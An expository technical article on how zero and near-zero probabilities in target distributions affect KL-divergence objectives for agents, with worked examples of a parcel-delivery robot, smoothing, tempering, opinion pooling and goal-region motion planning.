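# Zero-Probability Outcomes in Target Distributions for Agents

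## How a zero in a target distribution becomes an infinite penalty

Designers of artificial agents usually state a goal as a reward, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to make the average reward as large as it can. A goal can also be a target distribution, which specifies how often each outcome should happen, and the agent tries to match those frequencies. For example, a warehouse robot might aim to leave half its parcels in one bay and half in another, or a language model might aim to answer in five languages equally often. The usual measure of how well the agent does is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the agent's distribution matches the target exactly and grows as the two become more different.

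Designers can easily miss how this measure treats zero probabilities. If the target gives an outcome probability zero, any behaviour that might produce the outcome gets an infinitely bad score. If the target instead gives it one chance in ten quadrillion, the penalty is finite, and often small enough that the agent will accept it for a minor gain.

### Goals written as distributions

*Action and Perception as Divergence Minimization* (Hafner, Ortega and colleagues, 2020) presents a general form of the idea. An agent in an environment produces an actual distribution, q, over whatever the designer cares about, such as sensor readings, positions or finished deliveries. The agent partly controls q through its policy, the rule by which it picks actions. The paper defines the target distribution, p, "over the same support" as q, an important condition. The agent looks for the policy that minimizes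 the divergence between q and p.

A standard way to convert a reward into a target distribution is to raise e to the reward r(x) of each outcome x and divide by a constant Z so that the probabilities sum to one: p(x) = exp(r(x))/Z. An outcome's probability falls exponentially as its reward decreases. The same formula also converts a target distribution into a reward, because log p(x) equals r(x) up to a constant, and −log p(x) then serves as a penalty. *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions* (2020) applies this to robot planning. Its planner minimizes an objective that includes the expected negative log-probability of the robot's final state under the goal distribution.

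A forum post, *Utility Maximization = Description Length Minimization*, adds an interpretation from coding theory. An efficient code for p gives each outcome x a code word of length −log p(x), so more common outcomes have shorter code words, and an outcome of probability zero has no code word of finite length. On this reading, an agent that maximises expected utility pushes the world into states with short code words. One commenter points out that the argument assumes a finite world, since otherwise the constant Z may not exist.

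The penalty grows slowly as the target probability falls. With natural logarithms, it is measured in nats, and an outcome with target probability 0.5 has a penalty of 0.69 nats. The penalty is 4.6 nats at a probability of 0.01, 13.8 at one in a million, and 36.8 at 10⁻¹⁶. Each further tenfold drop in probability adds another 2.3 nats, without limit, and the penalty is infinite when the probability is zero.

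A finite reward never produces a zero in the target distribution, because exp(r) is positive for every r. *MAXINFORL* (Sukhija, Coros and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical reinforcement-learning method. Its target is proportional to the exponential of the sum of an action's estimated value and a bonus for informative actions, so every action keeps some probability. Exact zeros appear when someone specifies the target directly, as in "half to the left bay, half to the right, none broken".

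### Support and the two directions of KL

The support of a distribution is the set of outcomes to which it gives more than zero probability. A distribution with full support gives every possible outcome some. For a finite list of outcomes, the quantity that the agent minimises is

KL(q||p) = Σ q(x) log( q(x) / p(x) ).

This sum is the average of log(q(x)/p(x)) under the agent's distribution q, where p is the target. Where q(x) is zero, the term counts as zero by convention, which matches the limit as q(x) approaches zero. An outcome the agent never produces therefore adds nothing, whatever its target probability. Where p(x) is zero and q(x) is not, the ratio divides by zero and the whole sum is infinite. This holds whether the agent produces the outcome one time in two or one time in a trillion, because infinity times any positive number is infinite. The textbook *Optimization, Optimal Control,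 and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) gives the same rule for continuous outcomes, with sets in place of single points.

KL(q||p) is called reverse KL, or the information projection when the agent minimises it. Forward KL, KL(p||q), averages log(p/q) under the target and is infinite when q gives zero probability to an outcome the target allows. *A Note on the Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Discretized Empirical Distributions* (2026) observes that one direction can be finite while the other is infinite if the support of one distribution is strictly inside the support of the other. For example, a robot that only ever uses the left bay has a finite reverse KL to a half-and-half target but an infinite forward KL. *Breaking Entropy Bounds* (2026), a paper on faster training of language models, uses the customary labels "zero-forcing" for reverse KL and "zero-avoiding" for forward KL.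 The labels reflect that the agent can drop an outcome the target includes without an infinite penalty under reverse KL, but not under forward KL.

The condition in Hafner and colleagues' definition, that p and q share a support, keeps KL finite in both directions when the list of outcomes is finite. But q depends on the policy, so the condition may hold for one policy and fail for another. Wu, Kang and Yin (2026), whose method *IncentRL* adds a KL penalty to an ordinary reward, note that with finitely many outcomes, reverse KL is finite as long as the support of q lies inside the support of p.

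With continuous outcomes, the KL penalty can grow without limit even when the target has no zeros. Stein, Datar and Ay (2026), in *Well-Posed KL-Regularized Control via Wasserstein and Kalman-Wasserstein KL Divergences*, warn that KL "becomes infinite under support mismatch". They also describe how, in linear systems with Gaussian noise, the KL penalty on control becomes singular as the noise vanishes. Two Gaussians with different means and the same variance have positive density everywhere, but the KL divergence between them is the squared distance between their means divided by twice the variance, so it grows without limit as the variance shrinks.

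### Matching the target or going for its peak

Some objectives look like reverse KL and differ from it by one term. Reverse KL splits into two parts:

KL(q||p) = (average under q of −log p) − (entropy of q).

The first part is the cross-entropy objective. Entropy measures how widely the agent spreads its outcomes, so subtracting it rewards spread. An agent that minimises cross-entropy alone gets no such reward, so it aims for the most probable outcome under the target.

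In *Understanding the origin of information-seeking exploration in probabilistic objectives for control*, Millidge, Seth and Buckley (2021) call the first an "evidence" objective and the second a "divergence" objective. They ran both on a target that mixed two bell curves, centred at 1 and 4. Under the evidence objective, the agent's distribution collapsed to a sharp spike at the target's highest point. Under the divergence objective, it matched the target almost exactly. They connect this difference with probability matching, a puzzle in psychology. When one option gives a reward 90% of the time and another 10% of the time, people often pick the worse one about a tenth of the time, which matches the distribution of rewards well but earns less than always picking the better one.

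The split also shows that expected utility leaves the scale of the rewards unsettled. Doubling every reward does not change the behaviour of an agent that maximises expected reward. But it sharpens the target from exp(r)/Z to exp(2r)/Z, so an agent that minimises reverse KL will spread its outcomes less. Hafner and colleagues recover expected utility as the limiting case in which the target is so sharp that it outweighs the entropy.

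The two objectives agree when the target assigns an outcome exactly zero probability. Entropy over n outcomes is at most log n, which is 1.1 nats for three outcomes, so subtracting it from an infinite penalty still leaves an infinite penalty. The difference between the objectives matters when the target assigns an outcome a very small but nonzero probability.

### A delivery robot with three outcomes

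A robot carries fragile parcels. Each trip ends with the parcel in the left bay, in the right bay, or broken. The designer wants an even split between the bays and no breakage, so the target distribution is (0.5, 0.5, 0).

Suppose the robot has some policies that never break anything. A perfect split scores 0, (0.9, 0.1, 0) scores 0.37 nats, and taking every parcel to the left bay scores 0.69, the worst score a safe policy can get. A policy with a one-in-a-billion chance of breakage scores infinity, even if it splits the rest perfectly. The robot will therefore send everything to the left bay rather than run that risk. The zero works as a hard constraint that no gain elsewhere can offset. Some designers want this constraint, but others set a zero without realizing that it imposes one.

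Now suppose that every policy breaks at least one parcel in a million, because floors are wet and grippers slip. Every policy then scores infinity, so the objective does not distinguish one that breaks a parcel in a million from one that breaks every second parcel. Hafner and colleagues allow for targets that the agent cannot reach in its environment. With a finite divergence, the agent can settle for the nearest distribution it can achieve, but here every achievable distribution is infinitely far from the target. The scores also cannot guide a learning algorithm, because the difference between two infinite scores is undefined. Wu and colleagues advise programmers to skip the penalty calculation entirely when its weight is zero, because multiplying zero by infinity does not give a usable number.

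Language models typically give every possible text some nonzero probability, so a target that excludes any text gives all such models the same infinite penalty. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) considers a target that excludes all invalid answers and concludes that the standard reverse-KL objective is "provably unable" to aim at it.

Kulkarni, Vepuri and colleagues (2026) encountered a smaller version of this problem at Meta, described in *MaD-RL*. They trained a language model to spread its mathematics solutions over five languages, and one of their targets was (0, 0, 1/3, 1/3, 1/3), with English and Chinese at zero. They had first tuned the model to use all five languages about equally, so when reinforcement learning began, roughly two in five solutions were in English or Chinese. Each solution earns a reward of log p − log q for its language, which is minus infinity for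 an English solution if the target is exactly zero. For the reverse-KL runs, they replaced the zeros with small positive numbers, a method called smoothing. Reverse KL then came closer to this target than the three other measures on both mathematics datasets, and did the same on a programming task with a target of the same shape.

### What a near-zero outcome costs

Suppose the robot's designer makes a similar repair and changes the target for breakage from 0 to 10⁻¹⁶. The other two numbers barely change. The new target looks very strict, since a robot that met it while making a million deliveries a day would break about one parcel every 27 million years.

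The robot can choose between two policies. The careful policy uses only safe routes, and the safe route to the right bay is usually blocked, so the policy's outcome probabilities are (0.9, 0.1, 0). The other policy takes a shortcut over a ramp. It splits deliveries evenly between the bays but breaks one parcel in a hundred, so its outcome probabilities are (0.495, 0.495, 0.01).

For the careful policy, the left bay contributes 0.9 × log(0.9/0.5) = 0.529 and the right bay contributes 0.1 × log(0.1/0.5) = −0.161, for a total of 0.37 nats. For the short cut, breakage contributes 0.01 × log(0.01/10⁻¹⁶) = 0.322 and the two bays together contribute −0.010, for a total of 0.31 nats. The robot takes the short cut because its total is lower, even though the short cut breaks parcels a hundred trillion times as often as the target specifies and the careful policy breaks none.

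The table sets these policies beside three others, with all scores in nats and lower scores better.

| Policy (left, right, breakage) | Reverse KL, breakage target 0 | Reverse KL, breakage target 10⁻¹⁶ | Cross-entropy, breakage target 10⁻¹⁶ | Forward KL, breakage target 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.5, 0.5, 0) | 0 | 0.00 | 0.69 | 0 |
| (0.9, 0.1, 0) | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| (1, 0, 0) | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | infinite |
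| (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) | infinite | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.01 |
| (0.25, 0.25, 0.5) | infinite | 17.73 | 18.77 | 0.69 |

If a safe and even split were available, the robot would choose it. When it has to trade safety against evenness, two things make breakage more acceptable to it. The logarithm turns sixteen orders of magnitude into a penalty of about 37, and averaging reduces that to about 0.37 because breakage happens on only one trip in a hundred. An uneven split is penalised on every trip.

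Cross-entropy reverses the choice, with scores of 0.69 and 1.05, because when the two bays have equal targets, the score doesn't depend on how the robot divides parcels between them. This safer choice depends on the equal targets. With a target of (0.9, 0.1, 10⁻¹⁶), a cross-entropy agent choosing between always delivering safely to the right and trying for the left with some breakage will tolerate breakage on nearly 6% of trips. Forward KL is even more permissive. It has no term for breakage and counts only the deliveries that breakage displaces, so a robot that broke 40% of its parcels and split the rest evenly would tie with the careful one.

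The designer would have to lower the target probability of breakage below about 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ before the robot preferred the careful policy, and that would settle only this one comparison. With any positive target probability, the robot will accept some rate of breakage in exchange for a better split. The target probability determines how much breakage the robot will accept for a given improvement in the split. It does not cap how often breakage may happen, as a chance constraint would. A target probability of zero rules out the exchange entirely.

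Wu and colleagues limit the agent's penalty by giving every outcome a minimum target probability. Reverse KL then cannot exceed the logarithm of one over that minimum. For the robot, the limit is 36.8 nats, the score for breaking every parcel. In one of their examples, an agent's two outcomes have probabilities (0.3, 0.7) and the target is (1, 0), so the divergence is infinite. Changing the target to (0.999, 0.001) reduces the divergence to 4.22 nats, but Wu and colleagues stress that the replacement "defines a different objective".

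A reward can outweigh a finite divergence penalty. For example, an agent can match the target (3/4, 1/4) exactly and earn nothing, or produce the second outcome every time and earn a reward of one. Always producing the second outcome gives a divergence of log 4, about 1.39 nats, so the agent takes the reward if the weight on the divergence is below 0.72. If the target gave that outcome zero probability, the divergence would be infinite, and no finite reward would be large enough at any positive weight.

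Programmers can change a zero to a near-zero without deciding to, because they often add a tiny constant inside a logarithm to avoid a crash. The public code for *IncentRL* adds 10⁻⁸, which hardly matters there because its target has no zeros. In a program whose target had a zero, the same constant would replace the infinite penalty with one of about 18.4 nats.

### Three ways to get the support wrong

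*Forbidding the unavoidable* means assigning zero probability to an outcome that every available policy might produce, as in the wet floor example. Every policy then gets an infinite penalty, so they all tie. This mistake at least tends to be visible, because training fails or the program returns an error. It can also arise after the target is finished. A target that was sound for a robot with a perfect gripper becomes useless when the gripper wears.

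*Omitting the unforeseen* means assigning zero probability to an outcome because nobody thought of it. Suppose a clerk sometimes meets the robot at the door and takes the parcel by hand. The delivery is good, but the target includes only the two bays, so if delivery to the clerk counts as a separate outcome, it has zero probability and the same penalty as breakage. The robot will avoid the clerk however lopsided its deliveries become. Unlisted outcomes are common even in very simple tasks. In one experiment by Kulkarni and colleagues, the model had to name one of five valid answers to a question. At most 4% of its responses fell outside the list when the prompt included the five options, compared with at least 9.8% when it didn't. Their method gives such responses a fixed, finite penalty, which is sensible, but the designer then has to choose the penalty instead of deriving it from the divergence.

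*Allowing what should be forbidden* means giving positive probability to an outcome that the designer would never accept. This is the hardest of these mistakes to notice, because training runs smoothly, every score is finite, and 10⁻¹⁶ looks like "never" to anyone who reads the target. The usual fix for the other two mistakes, giving every outcome a little probability, causes this one, since a target with full support contains no prohibitions. A designer who wants the robot to cope with wet floors and helpful clerks but never take the ramp has to keep the ramp's probability at zero and make sure the robot can always avoid it.

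## Smoothing and tempering the target: a worked example

When a zero in the target makes every score infinite, designers usually try one of two fixes. Smoothing adds a little probability to every outcome. Power tempering raises every probability to the same power and rescales. The parcel robot's target is (0.5, 0.5, 0) for the left bay, the right bay and breakage. Smoothing makes the probability of breakage positive, but tempering leaves it at zero.

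### Smoothing with a uniform distribution

The smoothed target is

p′ = (1 − e)·p + e·u,

where u is a broad distribution, usually the uniform one, and e is a small number. For the robot, u is (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). With e = 0.03, each bay gets 0.97 × 0.5 + 0.01 = 0.495, and breakage gets 0.01.

Every policy now has a finite score. The worst possible score is log 100, or 4.6 nats, for breaking every parcel. On the wet floor, where some breakage is unavoidable, a policy that breaks one parcel in a million scores 0.01 and one that breaks every second parcel scores 1.61, so a learning algorithm can improve a policy by lowering its score.

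But the only policy with a perfect score of zero is now (0.495, 0.495, 0.01), which is the shortcut over the ramp. A robot that splits its deliveries evenly and never breaks anything scores 0.01 nats, which is slightly worse. An agent that can match the target exactly will therefore break 1% of its parcels even when it could break none. The mixture can be read as a robot that pursues the original target on 97% of trips and picks one of the three outcomes at random on the other 3%.

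This fault only affects a robot that can break fewer parcels than the smoothed target specifies. If the best available policy breaks 5% of parcels, the smoothed target still pushes the robot to break fewer. The incentive of 0.01 nats is also weak, so even a small separate penalty on breakage would cancel it, but the designer has to know to add one.

Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove a general version of the problem in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*. Suppose a trusted policy never takes some action, a base policy takes it with a tiny probability, and a third policy copies the base policy exactly. The divergence of the third policy from the base is zero, and the divergence of the trusted policy from the base can be arbitrarily small. Yet the divergence of the third policy from the trusted one is infinite. In the robot's case, a policy can score perfectly on the smoothed target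 and still incur an infinite penalty on the original.

The robot breaks parcels because of the entropy term in reverse KL. As long as breakage is rarer than the target specifies, breaking parcels slightly more often lowers the divergence. Hafner and colleagues treat this reward for spreading probability across outcomes as an inherent part of the objective.

The cross-entropy objective leaves it out. Under the smoothed target, the loss is 0.70 nats for a delivery to either bay and 4.61 for a breakage, so the robot never gains by breaking a parcel it could have delivered. But the robot still pursues the target's most probable outcome, as Millidge and colleagues found. Suppose the designer wants 60% of parcels in the left bay and 40% in the right. The smoothed target is (0.592, 0.398, 0.01), which gives a loss of 0.52 nats for the left bay and 0.92 for the right, so the robot sends every parcel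 to the left bay.

Cross-entropy is not reliably safe either once smoothing has reduced the penalty for breakage. With an original target of (0.9, 0.1, 0), the same smoothing gives (0.883, 0.107, 0.01). Suppose the robot can either deliver every parcel safely to the right bay or try for the left bay and break some on the way. It will prefer the left bay as long as it would break less than about 47% of the parcels. With 10⁻¹⁶ in place of 0.01, the limit was nearly 6%.

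### A method for estimating unseen events

Statisticians developed this kind of smoothing to estimate probabilities, not to state goals. *A Natural Law of Succession* (Ristad, 1995) traces it to Laplace, who in 1775 assigned probability (nᵢ + 1)/(n + k) to an outcome that had occurred nᵢ times in n trials with k possible outcomes. Historical records implied 1,826,213 sunrises in a row, so Laplace put the chance of no sunrise the next day at one in 1,826,215. Around 1900 the actuaries G. F. Hardy and G. J. Lidstone replaced the added 1 with an adjustable number λ. W. E. Johnson later explained the result as a mixture of the observed frequencies with the uniform distribution, which is the formula above with e = kλ/(n + kλ).

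Laplace's rule gives the robot's e = 0.03 after 97 deliveries without a breakage, since it then assigns breakage a probability of 1/(97 + 3) = 0.01. This estimate is reasonable. By the "rule of three", which *Confidence Intervals for Unobserved Events* (2022) extends to many outcomes at once, an event that has not occurred in n trials could still have a probability of up to about 3/n, at 95% confidence. So 97 deliveries without a breakage are compatible with a breakage rate of 3%. The added probability shrinks as the robot makes more deliveries without a breakage.

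A zero in a goal, unlike a zero in an estimate, prohibits an outcome. The designer who writes 0 for breakage knows that parcels can break, and no number of deliveries will change the designer's preference. Smoothing by a rule meant for estimates treats the prohibition as a gap in the data. Laplace saw a related problem even for estimates. He remarked that anyone who understood why the sun rises should be far more confident that it will rise tomorrow than the formula implies.

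The rule also depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. Ristad points out that most strings use only part of their alphabet (the King James Bible contains 66 distinct characters, while a computer file can use 256), yet Laplace's rule reserves probability for every unused symbol. Suppose the robot's software records 98 kinds of damage instead of one, but the designer's wishes have not changed. Uniform smoothing with e = 0.03 now gives damage a total probability of 2.94% instead of 1%.

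One way to solve this is to choose u more carefully, as language modellers did early on. *Building Probabilistic Models for Natural Language* reports that they seldom relied on the Good–Turing estimate alone. That estimate infers the probability of unseen events from the number of events seen exactly once. Good performance also required mixing in a simpler model that uses fewer preceding words.

A robot designer can also smooth only some of the zero-probability outcomes. Suppose the possible outcomes are left bay, right bay, handed to the clerk, and broken, in that order. Mixing 3% of (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0) into (0.5, 0.5, 0, 0) gives (0.495, 0.495, 0.01, 0), so handing to the clerk now has positive probability while breakage still has none. If the robot cannot avoid breakage, the infinite penalties return.

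### How low the floor has to be

If 1% is too much breakage to aim for, the designer can lower the floor, which is the smallest probability in the smoothed target. A floor of 10⁻¹⁶ removes the robot's incentive to break parcels just to match the target. It also deters the robot from some risky trades, but not others.

Suppose the robot compares a safe policy with a risky one. The risky policy causes a disaster with probability b and saves G nats elsewhere, for example through a more even split. If the floor for the disaster is f, the risky policy's score minus the safe policy's is, for small f,

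b·log(b/f) + (1 − b)·log(1 − b) − G.

The first term is the price of the disaster. The second is a small negative correction, because everything else now happens slightly less often. The robot rejects the risky policy when the whole expression is positive, and solving for f gives

f < b · exp( −[G − (1 − b)·log(1 − b)] / b ).

For small b the correction divides the answer by about 2.7, so a rougher rule, f < b·exp(−G/b), is good enough for most purposes.

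The careful policy (0.9, 0.1, 0) scores 0.368 nats. A risky policy that splits its successful deliveries evenly removes this entire amount, so G = 0.368. The table lists the floor the designer needs for different disaster rates.

| Disaster probability b | Floor needed to reject the risky policy | Penalty for one disaster at that floor (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10⁻³ | 7 |
| 0.01 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 42 |
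| 0.001 | 5 × 10⁻¹⁶⁴ | 376 |
| 0.0001 | 10⁻¹⁶⁰³ | 3,691 |

Deterring a risk ten times smaller takes a penalty roughly ten times larger. Since the penalty is only the logarithm of the floor, the floor has to fall exponentially. The last entry is far below about 5 × 10⁻³²⁴, the smallest positive number that double-precision arithmetic can hold, so a program that stored it as an ordinary probability would round it to zero and accidentally restore the infinite penalty.

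A fixed floor, however small, therefore does not act as a hard constraint against small risks. With a floor of 10⁻¹⁶, the robot will accept a breakage rate of up to about 1.2% to get the even split. Lowering the floor to 10⁻³² only reduces that limit to about 0.55%.

The problem is less serious when the possible gain is limited. An even split lowers the score by at most 0.69 nats, because that is the score of the worst safe policy. A robot with a floor of 10⁻¹⁶ and at least one safe policy will therefore never choose to break more than about 2.2% of its parcels, which some designers could accept.

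Adding a reward to the objective removes the limit on G. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies this for language models, where a KL penalty keeps the trained model close to a base model while training maximizes a learned reward. The paper derives the same cost for a policy that usually copies the base model but produces one chosen text in a share α of cases. The cost is approximately α·log(α/q₀), where q₀ is the text's probability under the base model. The paper also proves that if the reward is heavy-tailed, meaning that extremely high rewards are not extremely rare, some policies reach an arbitrarily high average reward at an arbitrarily small KL cost. Such a policy very rarely produces a text with a very high reward. As these rewards become more extreme, their log-probability under the base model falls too slowly for the KL cost to offset the gain.

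The measured rewards looked light-tailed, and in one worked case the penalty was clearly strong enough to be a deterrent. A search for high-reward texts found one whose probability under the base model was about 10⁻⁵⁸². Producing it 1% of the time would incur a penalty of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The penalty is a deterrent here because the text's probability is so small and its reward is modest. A designer who picks a floor by hand is unlikely to set it close to 10⁻⁵⁸².

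### Power tempering

Power tempering replaces the target with

p_T(x) = p(x)^(1/T) / Z,

where T is the temperature and Z makes the probabilities sum to one. A T above 1 flattens the target. Statisticians use the operation to help sampling algorithms move between separate peaks, and *Tuning Tempered Transitions* (2010) describes the flattened distribution as being "on the same support" as the original. Zero to any positive power is zero, so every exact zero survives. The robot's target does not change at all: (0.5, 0.5, 0) is the same at every temperature, because its two positive entries are already equal. Tempering is no help on the wet floor.

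Tempering weakens near-zero probabilities. Suppose the target for breakage is 10⁻⁶ and T = 2. The square root of 10⁻⁶ is 10⁻³, the square root of each bay's probability is about 0.707, and after rescaling, breakage has a probability of about 7 × 10⁻⁴. The penalty for a breakage falls from 13.8 to 7.3 nats, and the breakage rate the robot will accept in exchange for an even split rises from about 4% to about 9%. In general, tempering divides each penalty by T and adds the constant log Z, which amounts to dividing every reward by T. Tempering can therefore soften a yes-or-no verifier only if the verifier's rejection enters as a finite reward.

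Like uniform smoothing, tempering is sensitive to how the designer lists the outcomes. *Sampling from multimodal distributions with warm starts* (2025) shows that when a distribution combines two bell curves of different widths, tempering can distort their relative weights exponentially badly in high dimensions. In the robot's case, dividing one bay into more outcomes is enough to distort the weights. Suppose its software records the left bay as one outcome and the right bay as 100 shelf positions, each with probability 0.005. At T = 2, the left bay's share drops from one half to one eleventh.

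A temperature below 1 sharpens the target, which can partly undo the fault in smoothing. Raising (0.495, 0.495, 0.01) to the fourth power and rescaling reduces breakage from 1% to about 8 × 10⁻⁸ and keeps the bays even. But when the bays are uneven, sharpening exaggerates the difference between them, so the smoothed 60–40 target becomes roughly 83–17.

Sharpening therefore falls between the two objectives. Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, show that minimising reverse KL to a distribution raised to the power α is the same as minimising (α × cross-entropy) − entropy. At α = 1 this is ordinary reverse KL, and as α grows the cross-entropy term dominates.

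Talwar and colleagues also tested whether matching a sharpened target helps. They fine-tuned language models towards the fourth power of the models' own distributions and tested them on mathematics and science questions. The fine-tuned models were more accurate than ordinary low-temperature sampling only when the original model was already reasonably well suited to the task. The formula would suggest this result, because raising a distribution to a power does not change the order of outcomes by probability. If a bad outcome is already the most likely, sharpening makes it even more likely.

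A language model's temperature setting is a different operation, because it tempers each token (a word or part of a word) separately. *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) proves that the two operations generally give different distributions over whole texts, and *Sharpen Without Search* (2026) gives a small example with two-token answers. The first token is *a* with probability 0.6 and *b* with probability 0.4. After *a*, the second token is *a* with probability 0.9. After *b*, both tokens are equally likely. Squaring the probabilities of whole answers and rescaling leaves 21.3% on answers that start with *b*, while squaring token by token leaves 30.8%. The whole-answer figure is lower because no single answer starting with *b* is very probable. Someone who sets a floor for complete outcomes and then tempers step by step will therefore get different probabilities from those intended. Both methods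 leave exact zeros at zero, because an outcome has probability zero only if one of its steps does.

### Vetoes when several parties set the target

Smoothing takes a weighted arithmetic mean of the target p and a uniform distribution u. Power tempering with T above 1 takes a weighted geometric mean of the same two distributions, rescaled to sum to 1. Because u is constant, rescaling p^(1/T) times u^(1−1/T) gives p_T. Smoothing therefore gives zero-probability outcomes some probability, while tempering leaves them at zero. The two means differ in the same way when they combine distributions from different people.

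Opinion pooling merges several people's probabilities into one distribution. *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling* (Dietrich and List, 2014) compares linear pooling, which takes a weighted average, with geometric pooling, which raises each person's probability to the power of that person's weight, multiplies the results, and rescales them to sum to one. The paper is about pooling beliefs, such as a panel's climate forecasts, but the same arithmetic applies to goals.

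Suppose the owner of the parcels wants (0.5, 0.5, 0), and the dispatcher, who cares more about speed, proposes (0.7, 0.2, 0.1). With equal weights, linear pooling gives (0.6, 0.35, 0.05), so the robot should break one parcel in twenty. Geometric pooling gives (0.65, 0.35, 0), which preserves the owner's zero. Lee, Kondor and Ngo (2025), in *Probabilistic Modeling of Latent Agentic Substructures in Deep Neural Networks*, call this the "veto effect". They compare linear pooling to random dictatorship, since it is equivalent to picking one party at random and following that party's distribution. A linear pool assigns zero to an outcome only if every party with positive weight does.

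Under geometric pooling, an exact zero vetoes an outcome at any positive weight, but a near-zero does not, because its influence shrinks with the weight. Suppose the owner's weight is 1% and the dispatcher's is 99%. If the owner gives breakage a probability of exactly zero, the pool does too. If the owner gives it 10⁻¹⁶ instead, the pool gives it about 7%. Near-zeros still have more influence under geometric than under linear pooling when the weights are equal. In an example from *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (2022), the geometric pool of (0.001, 0.999) and (0.5, 0.5) is about (0.03, 0.97), while a plain average is about (0.25, 0.75).

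Designers can give parties vetoes without meaning to. Lee and colleagues show that if an agent minimises a weighted sum of reverse KL divergences, one to each party's target, its ideal distribution is the geometric pool, which allows vetoes. (They call this direction of KL "forward".) The weighted sum equals the reverse KL to the geometric pool plus a constant. *KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) uses the same identity for language models that have to stay close to several reference models. For the owner and the dispatcher, the constant is 0.097 nats. It comes from their disagreement, and no policy can bring the weighted sum below it. Minimising the weighted sum of divergences in the other direction, from each party's target to the agent's distribution, leads to the linear pool, which has no vetoes.

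Together, the parties' vetoes can also rule out every outcome. If the owner allows only the left bay and the dispatcher only the right, every outcome has a zero from someone, so the product is zero everywhere and can't be rescaled into a distribution. This can happen even when any two parties have an allowed outcome in common, as when three parties each forbid a different one of the robot's three outcomes. Dietrich and List therefore define geometric pooling only for distributions with full support. *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF* (2020), which merges experts' judgements for statistical studies, gives both a single expert's zero and a lack of overlap between experts as reasons to use linear pooling.

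That caution is sensible for beliefs, because one overconfident expert should not be able to rule out something the others think possible. But the owner of the parcels may want a veto over goals. Smoothing each party's target before pooling guarantees that a pooled target exists, but it turns every veto into a near-zero probability that the other parties can outweigh. A designer who wants to keep the vetoes has to keep the zeros and check that at least one outcome has a positive probability in everyone's target.

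## A robot that must finish inside a region

The parcel robot had only three possible outcomes, but a robot that parks in a bay or puts a cup on a table can finish in infinitely many positions. Engineers usually describe the goal as a region, where every position inside counts as success and every position outside as failure. In *Planning under Uncertainty to Goal Distributions*, first released in 2020 and revised in 2022, Adam Conkey and Tucker Hermans of the University of Utah propose describing such a goal as a probability distribution. They argue that a robot often has to predict its goal, for instance from noisy sensors, and that a distribution can record how likely each position is to be right. A region such as a parking bay then becomes a uniform distribution, with the same density everywhere inside and zero density outside, so the target has zero density at almost every position.

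### Predicting where the robot will stop

The planner starts from a Gaussian estimate of the robot's current state, with a best guess and a covariance that describes how far off the guess might be in each direction. It then predicts how a proposed sequence of actions will change this estimate. For each action, it picks a few test points around the current best guess, runs them through a model of the robot's motion, and fits a new Gaussian to the results, adding some spread for motion noise. The Gaussian after the last action is q, the predicted distribution over the final state. The planner scores the sequence by how much q differs from the goal distribution p, plus penalties along the way for things like energy use, and searches for the sequence with the lowest score. Separate constraints keep the test points out of obstacles.

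Conkey and Hermans derive the score from "planning as inference", which chooses actions by assuming the result was optimal and inferring which actions the robot probably took. If the goal density measures how optimal a final state is, the derivation gives the cross-entropy objective. They also consider reverse KL.

Suppose a robot must park in a bay two metres wide, and only its position across the bay matters. The goal density is 0.5 per metre inside the bay and zero outside. If the robot moves exactly as planned, the cross-entropy is log 2, or 0.69, for every plan that ends in the bay and infinite for every other plan. This matches the usual meaning of a goal region, since no position inside is better than another. But it gives an optimiser no direction to follow, because a plan that misses by a centimetre scores the same as one that misses by ten metres. For this case, Conkey and Hermans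 suggest planners that search or sample many plans instead of methods that follow a gradient.

### Why Gaussian noise makes every plan infinitely bad

A Gaussian has positive density everywhere, so a robot with Gaussian motion noise always has some chance of stopping outside the bay. An agent's leakage is the total probability it puts on outcomes outside the target's support. Suppose the robot aims for the middle of the bay and its final position has a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. The edges are ten standard deviations away, and the leakage is about 1.5 × 10⁻²³. Reverse KL and cross-entropy are still infinite, as they are for a plan that aims at the wall, so neither objective favours aiming for the bay. The wet floor example has the same problem, but here the unavoidable failures come from the tails of a mathematical model. If the designer modelled the noise as bounded, a careful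 plan could have zero leakage.

A program may return a finite score when the true score is infinite. When a score has no exact formula, Conkey and Hermans approximate it using only the test points. A reverse score computed this way would be finite for any plan whose test points all fell inside the bay. One of their settings puts test points two standard deviations from the centre, so the program could give a finite score to a plan that misses the bay nearly 5% of the time.

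### Reversing the divergence

They fix this by using forward KL, which averages over the goal distribution instead of the robot's. The robot's Gaussian gives positive density to every point in the bay, so the logarithms are finite and the planner can compare plans. They call this switch "necessary" for uniform, single-point and truncated Gaussian goals (a truncated Gaussian is a bell curve cut off at the edges of a region). Smoothing the goal would also make the scores finite, but it would have the faults seen in the parcel robot example.

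The repair needs another adjustment when the goal is a single point. Forward KL from a point to a Gaussian is infinite too, because it subtracts the point's entropy, which is minus infinity for a continuous position. The forward cross-entropy, −log q(g), where g is the goal point, stays finite. Conkey and Hermans use this cross-entropy in their demonstrations. They treat it as interchangeable with forward KL because the goal's entropy is the same for every plan, but this holds only if that entropy is finite.

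The demonstrations use a simulated car that can drive forward and turn but cannot slide sideways. It has to steer around obstacles over 45 time steps, with Gaussian noise at each step. With the forward cross-entropy, the planner found paths to a rectangular region, a single point and a truncated Gaussian. With the reverse cross-entropy, it found a path to an ordinary Gaussian goal, which has full support. Only the goal distribution and the loss had to change between these cases. The pictures show planned paths with their predicted uncertainty. They illustrate what the method can express, but Conkey and Hermans do not report how often the car would reach each goal or compare the results with those of a conventional planner.

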